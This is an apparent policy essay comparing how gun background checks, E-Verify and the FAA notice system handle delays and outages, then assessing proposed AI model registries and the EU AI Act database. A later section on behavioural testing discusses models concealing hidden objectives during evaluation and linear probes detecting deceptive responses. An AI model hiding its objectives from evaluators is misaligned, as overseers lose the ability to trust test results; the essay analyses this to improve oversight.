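The FBI keeps working on a check after the deadline. If it then finds that the buyer was barred, it asks the dealer whether the gun has left the shop. If so, it notifies ATF, whose agents have to try to get the gun back. The FBI referred at least 2,232 such cases to ATF in 2025, according to Giffords. The FBI's report for 2023 counts 116,587 denials, including 3,139, or about one in 37, in which the buyer might already have had the gun. *The Charleston loophole* (CBS News, 2021) gives a higher figure during the pandemic, 5,807 for 2020 up to early November.

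In 2,519 of these sales, the FBI took an average of 25 business days after the dealer's inquiry to decide that the buyer should have failed the check, according to Giffords. A buyer who collected the gun as soon as the deadline passed would have had it for about a month by then. In 2023, ATF referred 2,128 such cases to its field offices, including some from states that run their own checks, but that figure doesn't show how many guns agents recovered.

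According to Giffords, the FBI reported no final outcome in 2024 for almost 71% of the checks that ran past three business days. The FBI eventually deletes unresolved checks from its system, so it may never find out whether those buyers were barred. If barred buyers were as common among the unfinished checks as among the finished ones, the true total for 2025 would be about 7,700 cases rather than 2,232. This estimate is rough because it applies the 2024 share to the 2025 count, and the unfinished checks may well differ from the finished ones.

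The Shooting Wire (2026), a gun trade publication, describes a much smaller problem. It says that 98% of delayed checks in 2019 were resolved and that only 0.01% of transfers led to a retrieval. The 98% is hard to reconcile with the figures from Giffords. If 10% of checks need review, 4% run past the deadline and 71% of those have no reported outcome, then more than a quarter of all delayed checks remain open. The figures are five years apart and the two sources may define "resolved" differently, but Giffords cites the more recent FBI report. The 0.01% figure has the same limitation as the 2,232 figure, because a retrieval can begin only after the FBI finishes the check.

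### The argument over the deadline

The rule became notorious in 2015, when a man with a history of illegal drug use bought a pistol because his check was still unfinished after three business days. About two months later, he killed nine worshipers at Emanuel AME Church in Charleston, South Carolina. Opponents call the rule the "Charleston loophole". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control*, others object to the word "loophole" because the law works as Congress meant it to.

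Supporters of the deadline worry that without it, an agency could block a lawful purchase by never finishing the check, and wouldn't have to give a reason. A buyer can't speed up the FBI or the county court that holds an old file. *A Right Delayed is a Right Denied*, an article in the National Rifle Association magazine America's 1st Freedom, calls the rule a failsafe against an "endless delay loop".

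The FBI's record on denials gives this worry some support. In 2023 it received 22,615 challenges from people who said it had wrongly denied them. It overturned 6,263 denials, a third of the challenges it had decided by the end of the year. The most common reason, in 27% of the reversals, was that fingerprints showed the buyer was not the person in the record. People who challenge a denial probably have better cases than those who don't, so the error rate across all denials is likely much lower. Still, someone whose name and description resemble a convicted criminal's could face a delay at every purchase.

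The main argument against the deadline is that three days has little to do with how long a difficult check takes. In domestic violence cases, a misdemeanor assault conviction bars someone from owning a gun if the victim was, for example, a spouse, but not if the victim was a stranger, and the record may not show which. The FBI then has to ask a local court or police department and wait for a reply. According to a Government Accountability Office report cited by Giffords, nearly a third of denials for these convictions between 2006 and 2015 took more than three business days. The deadline therefore runs out most often on the checks that are most likely to end in a denial.

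A longer deadline would catch some of these buyers. The *Enhanced Background Checks Act of 2025*, a House bill, would raise the minimum wait to ten business days, still well short of the 25 days that late denials take on average. Delaware already makes dealers wait up to 25 days and California up to 30, while Colorado, Florida, Oregon and Utah forbid the sale until the check clears. The American Bar Association wants Congress to repeal the federal deadline and give the agencies enough money to finish checks promptly. Repeal alone would leave lawful buyers waiting for as long as the agencies took.

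### Approvals that outlive the facts

Gun buyers can also rely on old approvals. In 28 states, certain permits let the holder skip the federal check at the counter if the state ran its own check and issued the permit within the past five years. A holder who commits a disqualifying crime in the fourth year can still buy a gun if the state doesn't revoke the permit at once. In the terms used for AI models, the maximum age is five years and the dealer has no live check to catch a revocation. To address this, Illinois requires its State Police to monitor databases continuously for changes that affect license holders, and requires private sellers to confirm at the time of sale that a license is still valid.

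A "proceed" answer from NICS expires much sooner. An upcoming ATF regulation gives the buyer and dealer about two months to complete the sale. If they take longer, the dealer must run a new check.

### Hiring: the worker stays while the case is open

Employers use E-Verify, a federal online system, to check that a new hire may legally work in the United States. At least one proposal for a government registry of AI models cites it as a precedent. The employer copies details from Form I-9, which every new hire completes, and normally has to open a case within three business days after the person starts work. E-Verify compares the details with Social Security Administration and Department of Homeland Security records. The person is usually already working when the answer comes.

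If the details don't match, E-Verify returns a "tentative nonconfirmation", or mismatch. This may be because the person has no right to work, or because an agency has an old surname or a typing error on file. A worker who contests the mismatch has eight federal working days to visit a Social Security office or contact Homeland Security, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *E-Verify System Offline Due to Government Shutdown* (2013) explains. The employer may not use the open case as grounds to dismiss the worker or take any other adverse action, according to E-Verify.

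The deadlines in the hiring check apply to the employer and the worker. A gun buyer benefits when the FBI is slow, because the sale can go ahead without a decision. A worker whose case is delayed at an agency keeps the job while waiting for a final result.

### What happens to the deadlines in a shutdown

E-Verify has gone offline in several government shutdowns because its funding lapsed. In the October 2013 shutdown, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs it, suspended the three-day rule for affected cases and stopped counting closed days toward the eight that workers have to contest a mismatch. Otherwise, employers would have broken the rule through no fault of their own, and workers would have lost days when they couldn't respond. Employers still had to complete Form I-9 on time, so they went on checking new hires' documents themselves.

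USCIS did much the same in 2025. E-Verify went offline on Wednesday 1 October and came back late on 7 October, with the government still shut down, according to SHRM's *E-Verify Restored Amid Government Shutdown* (2025). Dawn Lurie, an employment lawyer, told SHRM it was unclear how long the system would stay up, and advised employers to run their overdue checks as soon as possible. The official announcement came on 9 October, according to Bloomberg Tax's *E-Verify Resumes Operations After a Week of Unavailability* (2025).

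Employers then had until 14 October to open cases for everyone they had hired during the outage. Morgan Lewis' *USCIS Resumes E-Verify Operations During Ongoing Federal Government Shutdown* (2025) adds that they had to enter "E-Verify not available" as the reason a case was late. Workers already contesting a mismatch got six more federal business days, according to Equifax's *E-Verify Resumes Operations Despite Ongoing Federal Government Shutdown* (2025). There were six business days from 1 to 8 October, so the extension also covered the day between the system's return and the announcement. People with a Social Security mismatch could do nothing about it until E-Verify was running again.

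During the outage, employers could hire people and had to keep those with open cases, and they ran the missing checks afterwards. Postponing a check works well for a job because employment continues, so the employer can still act on a bad result a week later. The required explanation also lets an inspector see which employers couldn't run a check and which forgot. Hospital software that kept running during a registry outage could keep the same kind of record.

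A federal shutdown would not pause the deadline for gun checks. ATF counts days on which state offices are open, and they stay open when only the federal government closes.

### Flights: the night of 10 January 2023

Before a flight, pilots read Notices to Air Missions (NOTAMs), which warn of temporary hazards. These include closed runways, flocks of birds, volcanic ash and ice, according to WNYC's *A damaged file may have caused the outage in an FAA system*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the US system, which handles more than four million notices a year. As with a block-list, a missing notice normally means there is no known problem, so a pilot with an incomplete set could assume a closed runway is open.

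Late on 10 January 2023 the system became unreliable. Billy Nolen, then acting head of the FAA, described what followed to a Senate committee in *Statement of Billy Nolen* (Nolen, 2023). Technicians switched to a backup database and worked through the night, while the FAA updated airlines over a hotline. Flights continued, and the FAA received no reports of effects on operations. Early the next morning the system seemed to have recovered, but the notices still had formatting problems, so the FAA rebuilt the databases.

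At about 7:15 a.m. Eastern Time, as the morning rush approached, Nolen ordered a halt to all departures in the country. The FAA (2023) says the halt gave it time "to validate the integrity of flight and safety information". Newark and Atlanta began to release flights about an hour later because of congestion. Nolen lifted the order for the whole country at 9:07, after tests of the system. AVweb's *FAA Completes First Phase Of NOTAM System Overhaul* calls it the first nationwide ground stop since 2001.

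The halt lasted less than two hours. It disrupted more than 11,000 flights, according to Brewer (2023), the US government's chief records officer, who does not separate delays from cancellations. The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted more than 10,500 affected flights into, out of or within the country, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA blames contractor for recent outage that affected thousands of flights* (2023). Airlines had scheduled 21,464 departures from US airports that day.

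Senate staff also asked the FAA why airlines had been able to choose to fly in the hours before the halt, while the notice system was down, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Says 'Unintentionally Deleted Files' Prompted Computer Outage* (2023). The FAA had in effect failed open overnight and failed closed in the morning. That may have been reasonable, since far fewer flights leave at night, but the lack of reported trouble on one quiet night is weak evidence that it was safe. Nolen decided on the 7:15 change that morning, after consulting airlines and safety experts, rather than applying a maximum age set in advance.

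### Why the backup didn't help

The FAA traced the failure to contract staff who mistakenly deleted files while fixing the synchronization between the main database and its backup. It found no evidence of a cyberattack. A backup that copies every change immediately also copies mistakes. Staff eventually recovered the files from backup tapes.

The FAA then made the backup database run an hour behind the main one, so that staff have time to stop an error before it reaches the backup. It also began requiring at least two people to be present during maintenance, under the supervision of a federal employee. Because of the lag, the backup may lack the newest notices. If the main database fails just after a runway closes, a pilot who relies on the backup could miss the closure unless the FAA sends it another way. A model registry with a delayed backup could likewise lack recent suspensions.

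The FAA has since replaced the older of its two notice systems. The new service ran alongside the old one for some months, according to the Department of Transportation, and took over in April 2026. The FAA planned to retire the remaining old platform later that year, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Claims Victory in First Phase of NOTAM Overhaul* (2026). The switch took place on a Saturday between midnight and 4 a.m., and notices already in force stayed available, as the business aviation association NBAA (2026) had told its members they would. Pilots had a recent copy from a known time and knew when updates would resume, whereas in January 2023 they could not be sure their notices were complete.

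### Who pays for a wrong default

| | What happens without an answer | If going ahead was wrong | If stopping was wrong | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun sale | The dealer may sell after the deadline | People the buyer threatens or shoots | The buyer waits | Agents may recover the gun, but nobody can undo a shooting |
| Hiring | The worker keeps the job | The employer has to find a replacement | The worker loses pay and perhaps the job | The employer can end the job later; lost income is harder to restore |
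| Flights in 2023 | Airlines could fly overnight, then had to stop | Passengers and crew | Passengers and airlines lose hours or a day | A flight can leave later, but nobody can undo a crash |

Gun sales seem more like flights than hiring in how serious and permanent the harm could be. A wrong sale can lead to a death. A lawful buyer usually loses little by waiting another week, though one who fears an attack may lose a great deal. Yet the gun rule fails open, allowing the sale if the check returns no answer in time. Its supporters would answer that owning a gun is a constitutional right, so the government should have to justify each extra day of waiting, and that most buyers in the queue are probably lawful. That position gives the buyer's time a lot of weight compared with the safety of people who have no say in the sale.

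The incentives of the person who decides also matter. A gun dealer earns money from a sale and loses it by waiting, while the harm from a wrong sale falls mainly on strangers. The head of the FAA has nearly the opposite incentive and may stop traffic too readily, since a crash would bring far more blame than a morning of delays. An employer using E-Verify has less to decide, because the rule against adverse action applies even if the employer would prefer to replace the worker.

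The gun deadline is supposed to protect buyers from a slow agency, but when the FBI misses it, the FBI only gets more work, while the public bears the risk of an attack. Under a similar deadline for an AI registry, a hospital could use a model if the issuer hadn't finished its review in time, and patients would bear the risk.

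## Proposals for government registries of AI models

US law specifies what gun dealers and employers should do when a check gives no answer. Existing proposals for AI registries cover what developers should file in far more detail than how users should treat an old entry or a failed query, so hospitals would mostly have to work this out for themselves. The plan from McKernon and colleagues would not give models a safety verdict. Saparning would issue approvals, but with a formula that, as written, favors the most dangerous systems. A November 2026 proposal for AI agents specifies what happens when the connection fails, but it is untested.

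### Registration without a verdict

McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register the most capable models before giving the public access to them. They considered requiring registration earlier, as the United States does for new drugs before clinical trials begin, but decided against it because early filings would be less reliable and would include many models that never reach the public.

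The developer would name a legal entity and an emergency contact. It would report the model's size and the computation used in training to within 10%, and the amount of training data to within 5%. It would list the kinds of data used but not their sources. It would describe the model's design in enough detail for an expert to tell it apart from similar models, but not enough to copy it. The filing would also cover the model's main uses, its security and how the developer monitors it after release.

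Developers would have to share the results of any safety tests they had run, but the registry would not require particular tests or set a pass mark. McKernon and colleagues reject licensing because methods for testing AI are immature, and a license would enforce standards whose effects nobody understands well. They want the registry to give governments the information to write better rules later. A developer could therefore register a model with alarming test results, so an entry would not mean that anyone had judged the model safe.

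Most of the filing would be confidential. The public could look up only whether a particular developer had registered a particular model. Developers would report the "recalled" status, the field most useful to a hospital, but the public lookup would not show it. A hospital that looked up a recalled version could learn, correctly, that it was registered but not that it had been recalled.

### Up to six months out of date

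In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers report quarterly. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers without revealing much more about safety, while yearly updates would leave registry entries outdated. They proposed that developers confirm or update their entries twice a year.

Suppose a developer confirms its entry on 1 January 2027 and changes the model the next day. The next confirmation is due on 1 July, so the entry could misdescribe the model for 180 days. If changes are equally likely on any day, the average time from a change to the next confirmation is about three months.

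A developer would have to submit a complete filing before the next twice-yearly update if a new version exceeded the most capable one in its family by, for example, 20% in size, training computation, training data or score on a test of a dangerous capability. For a smaller change, it would usually file only the new version's name. Read literally, this would let a developer release three successive versions, each 15% larger than the last, without a complete filing. The newest would be 52% larger than the original, though the next twice-yearly update should reveal the growth.

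Size is also a poor guide to the changes that matter in a hospital. McKernon and colleagues point out that adjusting a trained model takes far less computation than training it, but can disproportionately change its behavior. Suppose a developer adjusts Model K to write shorter discharge summaries, and it starts leaving out drug allergies. The model is no larger and no better at anything dangerous, so the developer would file only a version name, and the detailed description would still describe the old version.

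The registry is intended mainly for government officials who want to know which companies are training the largest models, and they could probably manage with figures that are six months old. A hospital checking a model before sending it patients' notes would need more recent information.

### The duty to use only registered models

McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly through developers' customers. Businesses would have to verify that the models they use are registered, much as employers use E-Verify and pharmacies confirm that a prescriber has a license. Those that didn't would face fines that rise with the scale of use and, for large organizations, with turnover. An unregistered model would then lose most of its market without the government needing many inspectors. Prosecuting individual users would be a poor use of public money, so enforcement would focus on companies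 such as phone makers and search engine operators, which would demand proof of registration from developers.

The duty to register would apply only to models that meet the registry's thresholds, which makes a missing entry hard to interpret. A model would qualify if its training reached either 10^26 arithmetic operations or 10^14 tokens (small pieces of text or other data). The computation threshold would be 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on data from high-risk fields such as biological weapons. A hospital that found no entry for Model K would need to know how much computation and data its training used to tell whether the developer had broken the law or the model was too small to qualify. Developers don't always publish these figures, and the registry would keep them confidential.

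The proposed remedy is a contract in which the developer guarantees that its model is registered or doesn't need to be. A large hospital group could probably insist on this guarantee, but a small clinic might have to accept the developer's standard terms.

McKernon and colleagues do not say whether a business should check only when it adopts a model or before every use. They also don't say what to do if the registry doesn't respond or an entry is overdue for confirmation. On a plain reading of the duty, a hospital that couldn't reach the registry would have to wait before adopting a new model. It could more reasonably keep using a model it had looked up a month earlier, because a developer's registration conveys so little that it stays correct for a long time, even when the model changes.

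### A stamp on the product

As an alternative to the lookup, McKernon and colleagues suggest a "stamp of approval" that developers could display in their products and advertising. They compare it to the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection. The name is misleading because the scheme doesn't approve anything. They warn elsewhere about "safety-washing", in which the public believes a model is safe because of weak tests. A stamp could have the same effect.

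A stamp in an advertisement would also be less reliable than the padlock icon in a web browser. The browser shows the padlock after checking the website's certificate and its expiry date. The stamp is a fixed image, so it would look the same even after the developer recalled the model.

The proposal also includes digital certificates and a unique identifier for each registered model, which software could check. But McKernon and colleagues set no expiry date for the certificates and describe no way to revoke them, so even a genuine certificate would prove only that the developer had once registered the model.

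### Approving a deployment

Saparning's AI Deployment Authorisation Score, which he proposed in January 2026, would produce an actual verdict. It would apply to a deployment, meaning a model together with the way an organization uses it. He writes a deployment as

S = (M, D, A, H, C, U)

where M is the model, D its data, A the actions it can take, H the role of human reviewers, C the technical controls and U the intended use. The decision also depends on the jurisdiction. If the hospital stopped having a clinician read every draft, H would change and the hospital would need a new decision.

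This approach would help with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards, because it would count them as different deployments even if their weights were identical. The drawback is that the issuer could have many deployments to assess. If 500 hospitals each used four AI tools, there would be 2,000, unless the issuer could approve a standard setup for many hospitals at once. Saparning reports no trial, so it is unclear how long an assessment would take or what it would cost.

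### A formula that rewards risk

Each deployment would get five scores from 0 to 100. In high-risk settings, the issuer would approve it only if the lowest score reached a minimum, τ, set for the jurisdiction and use:

approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

The letters here stand for the scores in the table below, so A and C mean something different in the definition of a deployment. Saparning allows a separate minimum for each score. The rule is meant to stop a system from making up for weak human control with, for example, excellent records.

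The table gives invented scores for two hospital tools, and the minimum for every score is 70. This is a problem because two of the scores measure harm.

| Score | What it measures | Safer tool | More dangerous tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (R) | Probability and severity of harm | 10 | 90 |
| Alignment (A) | Fit with human goals, professional norms and rules | 85 | 85 |
| Externality (E) | Size of effects on third parties, such as discrimination | 15 | 85 |
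| Control (C) | Reliability of human override and shutdown | 90 | 90 |
| Auditability (T) | Completeness of logs and records | 80 | 80 |

The formula rejects the safer tool, whose lowest score is 10, and approves the more dangerous one, whose lowest score is 80. The obvious correction is to subtract Risk and Externality from 100 before applying the rule. The safer tool then passes with a lowest score of 80, and the more dangerous one fails with a 10.

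Saparning never mentions this step, but he probably had something like it in mind, because he writes elsewhere that a deployment should lose its authorization if its Risk score falls below the threshold. That rule makes sense only if a high score is good. The mistake seems to be in the definitions and would be easy to fix. It still matters because the paper presents its rules as ready for machines to execute, and software would apply the formula as written.

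For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also exceed the minimum. For a measure of harm, the corrected lower end comes from subtracting the upper end of the original interval from 100. Suppose a tool's Risk is 20, with an interval from 10 to 35. The corrected score is 80, with an interval from 65 to 90. The score exceeds the minimum of 70, but the lower end of its interval does not, so the issuer should reject the tool. A programmer who subtracted the original lower end, 10, from 100 would get 90 and approve it.

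### How an approval would end

Under Saparning's scheme, the issuer could suspend or revoke a certificate before it expired if a serious incident occurred, the evidence turned out to be wrong, the system changed beyond its approved scope or the regulator changed the thresholds. Revocations would appear in a public log that software could query. He says this would ensure that insurers, regulators and operators all saw the same status.

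Experience with web certificates suggests that separate records of a model's status would often disagree. Chung and colleagues found seven servers that reported certificate statuses contradicting their own certificate authority's list of revocations. Even an accurate record helps only people who have checked it recently.

Saparning also claims that a system that drifts out of compliance would lose its authorization automatically, but somebody would first have to notice the drift and decide that it was serious enough to justify revoking the authorization. In the earlier hospital example, that decision took 30 of the 46 hours between the finding and enforcement.

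One proposal relies on hashes to expose fake audits, but a hash can only show that someone altered a report after it was recorded. If an auditor invented the results, the hash would still match the report.

Insurers would be the scheme's main enforcers, since they would cover only deployments with an active certificate. Yet Saparning sets no maximum age for a registry response and no procedure for a hospital to follow when a query fails. A certificate stays active while the registry is offline, so the hospital would presumably keep its coverage. But if the issuer revoked the certificate during the outage, the hospital might not learn that it was uninsured until a patient made a claim. An insurer could instead require a successful query before every use, but then a registry outage would stop the tool at every hospital the insurer covered.

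### Refusing agents that aren't registered

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which goes further in dealing with lost connections. It would register AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one, and link each agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. The public record would show that the agent was registered and whether its owner had revoked its authority, but would not name the owner. As with the plan from McKernon and colleagues, registration would not mean that anyone had judged the agent safe.

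Suppose the hospital has an agent that orders supplies from a wholesaler's agent. The hospital's agent presents a signed credential that sets out what it may do. The wholesaler's "legal interlock", a program that checks every action before it happens, compares the credential with the registry's signed record. An unregistered agent has no such record, so the interlock blocks any dealings with it.

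The wholesaler can keep a copy of the signed records, so it does not need a live connection to the registry. The hospital's agent also carries a copy of its own permissions and can keep working if it loses contact with the system that manages them. The parties' legal agreements limit how long these copies are valid.

For example, suppose the hospital's agent gets a credential at 09:00 that is valid for six hours, and the hospital revokes it at 10:00. If the notice never reaches the wholesaler, its interlock could accept the credential until it expires at 15:00. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the validity period limits how long others can rely on a revoked credential. The lifetime of a short-lived web certificate works the same way.

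A system called the control plane, separate from the public registry, would hold each agent's current status. It would send a revocation directly to the interlocks that need it and update the registry afterwards, so an outsider who checked only the registry could see an older status than the parties themselves.

The agreements could also delay a revocation by requiring notice or giving the agent's owner time to correct a breach. With a seven-day notice period, an agent could keep working for a week after the decision to revoke, even if every computer was functioning normally. The parties could instead agree to narrow the agent's permissions when stopping it entirely would be too disruptive.

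Blycha and colleagues also consider who should pay for what an agent does after its owner has revoked its authority. Under common law, the owner may still be bound by a deal if the other side acted in good faith and had no notice of the revocation. The proposed system would record when the authority legally ended and when the agent actually stopped, so the parties could measure the gap and decide in their contract who bears the losses during it.

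Before every action, the interlock would also check that the running system was the one in the registry, whereas an entry under the McKernon plan could be wrong for six months. The check works best when the model doesn't change. For a model that changes on someone else's servers, the credential might only record the provider's assurance about the current version, which the hospital would again have to trust.

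A person could still run an unregistered copy of a downloadable model on a private computer. The system would only block that copy from dealing with participants, so it would have little effect until many organizations had joined. Blycha and colleagues have not yet specified in technical detail how agents would present their authority, and they list testing as future work. They also invite governments and companies to confidential commercial discussions, so they have an interest in seeing the design adopted.

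### What tests can support

Even a registry that delivers its records instantly could lack reliable information to put in them. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that common safety tests can't provide. Most of these tests are behavioral, meaning evaluators give a model tasks and examine what it does. Such tests can't confirm that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one.

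Suppose an issuer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always conceal the objective during tests, a clean result leaves the chance at 1%. If the tests would expose it 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.7%. Tests that sometimes expose hidden objectives are therefore useful, but a clean result doesn't justify a record that rules them out.

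Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They compared the model access needed to check the required claims with the access independent evaluators usually have. In the seven cases they examined most closely, the usual access was never enough to check all the claims. Their ratings depend partly on judgment, but they report that the overall result held when they changed the most debatable ratings.

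Evaluators can learn more by looking inside a model with a linear probe, a simple program trained to recognize patterns in the model's internal activity. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, that error rate would produce about ten false alarms for every real detection. The method also requires access to the model's weights and internal activity, which independent evaluators seldom get. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such techniques are not yet good enough to settle the question on their own. They want developers to extend their voluntary arrangements with outside evaluators to include these techniques, and lawmakers to limit how much weight behavioral tests carry.

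The objection is strongest against Saparning's scheme. An Alignment score of 85 would depend heavily on how a model behaved in tests. Its confidence interval could show how much the results varied, but not whether the model would behave differently outside the tests. McKernon and colleagues mostly avoid the objection because their stamp doesn't give a verdict, provided that nobody mistakes it for one. Blycha and colleagues reply that their system would block forbidden actions whatever the agent's objectives were. That helps only with actions that pass through an interlock and that someone thought to forbid.

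A registry that gives verdicts could limit them to claims that tests can support. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioral tests are often adequate for narrow questions, such as whether a model has a particular ability or treats groups of people differently. An evaluator could check 5,000 randomly chosen summaries by Model K for missing drug allergies. If none had that error, the true rate would probably be below 6 in 10,000, as long as the model and the mix of patients stayed the same. A hospital could use that figure without knowing whether Model K was safe more broadly.

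Tests also support suspensions better than approvals. One discharge summary that leaves out an allergy proves that the model can make that mistake, but it is impossible to prove that it never will, however many correct summaries it writes. An issuer could therefore justify suspending a model's use for discharge summaries with little evidence, while a general approval would need evidence that nobody currently knows how to collect.

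### What to store, and who can check it

There is no agreement on what a registry should store, since each extra field is more information to verify and protect. McKernon and colleagues want the reported training computation to fall within 10% of an independent assessment, so someone outside the company would need enough access to make that assessment. They also concede that regulators would struggle to verify descriptions of a model's design, and that developers might therefore keep them vague.

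McKernon and colleagues suggest asking developers for the result of each individual test where possible, along with any successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Other evaluators could use these details to check the developer's conclusions, but criminals could also use them to find the model's weaknesses. Keeping the details confidential only helps if the registry is secure. McKernon and colleagues point to the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records.

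A registry could keep the details confidential but publish what kind of evidence it had. Seth and Sankarapu use a scale of access that runs from observing a model's behavior, through reading its documentation, to examining its internal workings. The evidence field in the hospital's record could read "behavioral tests by an outside evaluator, no access to weights". The hospital might accept that evidence for a model that writes discharge summaries for a clinician to read, but not for one that prescribes drugs by itself. The hospital would still have to trust the issuer to describe the evaluator's access honestly.

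## Public registers in EU, Chinese and US state law

The European Union, China and New York all have AI registration requirements, but a hospital would not find an independent issuer's dated verdict on a model in any of their registers. The EU's database will list AI systems, each with a status entered by the seller. It isn't running yet, although the duty to register in it seems to have begun in August 2026. China's list is closer to a register of approvals, because a service must undergo a security assessment before the regulator adds it. New York registers developers, and a California measure concerns auditors.

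### What the EU database will hold

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treats certain uses as "high-risk" and lists many of them in its Annex III, including sorting job applicants, marking exams and deciding which emergency patients need treatment first. The provider, the company that sells a system for one of these uses under its own name, must register it before putting it on the market, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they sell there, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

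Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires registration only for the uses listed in Annex III. Drafting discharge summaries is not one of them, so the hospital would probably find no entry for its drafting tool. A tool that ranks patients in the emergency department would need an entry. AI in a scanner or another medical device can be high-risk under a different annex, but Article 49 does not require registration on that basis.

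The European Commission's *Annex VIII* gives the official list of fields. The table compares them with the seven fields of the hospital's hypothetical record.

| Field in the hospital's record | What the EU entry contains |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | The system's trade name and any other reference that identifies it unambiguously |
| Scope of use | The intended purpose, the countries where it is on sale and the instructions for use |
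| Status | On the market or in service; no longer so; recalled |
| Issuer | The provider, which fills in the entry itself |
| Evidence | The provider's declaration that the system meets the law and, for some systems, an outside assessor's certificate |
| Issue date | No field |
| Next update | No field, though a certificate has an expiry date |

The entry describes a system and has no field for the model inside it. Every field could stay accurate even if a host rerouted the triage tool's questions to a newer model, as Google did with Gemini. The provider must describe the system's "operating logic", but only briefly and in basic terms.

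Outside certificates will also be rare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lists the kinds of system that outside assessors can apply to examine. The only Annex III systems it includes are biometric ones, such as those that identify faces or claim to recognize emotions. For most other Annex III uses, the evidence in the database will be the provider's own declaration.

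### A status without a clock

The status field has no value for "under review" or "suspended". Its existing values are also slightly unclear, because the annex separates "no longer placed on the market/in service" from "recalled" with a comma, so they could be read as one option. A hospital would want to tell them apart, because a provider may stop selling a triage tool when a newer version replaces it, whereas a recall usually means that something is wrong with the copies already in use.

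Providers must keep their entries "up to date", but the annex sets no deadline. A provider that recalls its tool and changes the entry three weeks later may or may not have complied. A provider that goes bankrupt might leave "on the market" in the database for years. A hospital can't calculate the publication delay from this duty, and without a confirmation date in the entry, it can't tell an accurate record from an outdated one.

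Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the Commission runs the database, providers submit information about their systems, and public bodies submit information about their own use. The public part has to be easy to search and machine-readable, so the hospital's software could download the entries and check its own copy, as a browser does with a list of revoked certificates. Recording the download time would show how old the copy is, but not when the provider last looked at the entry.

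Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a restricted section of the database, open only to the Commission and certain national authorities. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, will go into national registers instead. A member of the public therefore can't tell from searching the public database whether a provider has registered a police system.

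A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though the use is on the list, for example because the software performs only a narrow procedural task. It must still register the system and name the exemption it relies on. Until July 2026 the law also required a short summary of its reasons. The EU removed that requirement to cut paperwork. It argues in the amending regulation that this doesn't weaken protection, since the provider must still document its assessment and authorities can ask for it. Authorities can therefore check the provider's reasoning, but a hospital can see only which exemption the provider claimed and can't judge whether the claim is sound.

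### What public authorities must do

If a public authority finds that a high-risk system it plans to use is missing from the database, it must not use the system and must tell the provider or distributor, according to paragraph 8 of the European Commission's *Article 26*. A missing entry therefore prevents public authorities from using a system, as it should in an allow-list, even though nobody has approved the systems that are listed.

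The rule is partly self-enforcing because a public authority must register its own use of a system before that use starts, and its entry must include the web address of the provider's entry. If the provider never registered the triage tool, a state hospital that counts as a public authority has no address to give and can't complete its own registration.

Paragraph 8 depends only on whether the system is in the database. A recalled system stays there with the status "recalled", so this paragraph alone would not stop a hospital from using it. Paragraph 5 probably would, because it requires anyone who uses a high-risk system professionally to suspend its use if they have reason to think that it may present a risk even when used as instructed. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. A status of "recalled" would be a good reason to suspend use,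 but "no longer placed on the market" might not be, since old software can be safe.

Private users have only this second duty. A private clinic that found no entry for its triage tool could keep using it, because a missing entry suggests poor paperwork more than danger. The clinic can register its own use voluntarily, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but paragraph 8 does not oblige it to look the tool up. A public hospital and a private one could therefore face opposite defaults when the same software has no entry.

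Taken literally, paragraph 8 is also too broad. It bans the use of any high-risk system missing from the EU database, but the law keeps infrastructure systems in national registers and doesn't require entries for AI that is high-risk only as part of a medical device. A state hospital that found no entry for the AI in its new scanner could conclude that it must not use the scanner. The EU is very unlikely to have intended this. A court would probably apply the ban only to systems that had to be in the database, but any software the hospital used to apply the ban would need that exception written into it.

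### When the database doesn't answer

Neither article covers what to do during an outage. A hospital that can't open the database could argue that it may keep using a system, since it hasn't "found" that the system is missing. But a public authority must also register a new use before starting it, which it can't do while the database is down. On a plain reading, then, an outage delays new uses but doesn't affect existing ones. The American gun check has much the same effect when its system is down.

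That result seems sensible for a hospital, because waiting a day to introduce a triage tool does little harm, while switching off one that nurses already depend on could be dangerous. But paragraph 8 concerns systems an authority plans to use and sets no interval for checking again, so a hospital could look up the tool once, in January 2028, and miss a recall in March.

If a hospital identifies a serious incident and can't reach the provider, the law applies the rules for providers' own incident reports to the hospital, with the necessary changes. The regulator can therefore still receive a report. The law has no similar provision for a database that fails to respond.

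### A duty that started before its database

The dates are out of order because the July 2026 amendments postponed some parts of the Act and not others.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The duty to register begins to apply | 2 August 2026 |
| The Commission opens the database | Expected in the second half of 2027 |
| The ban on using unregistered systems begins for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
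| Older systems intended for public authorities must comply | 2 August 2030 |

The first date comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49*. The third comes from the same site's *Article 26*, which gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported the expected opening in July. He noted that the amendments hadn't delayed the separate article on registration, so companies might still have to register by 2 August 2026.

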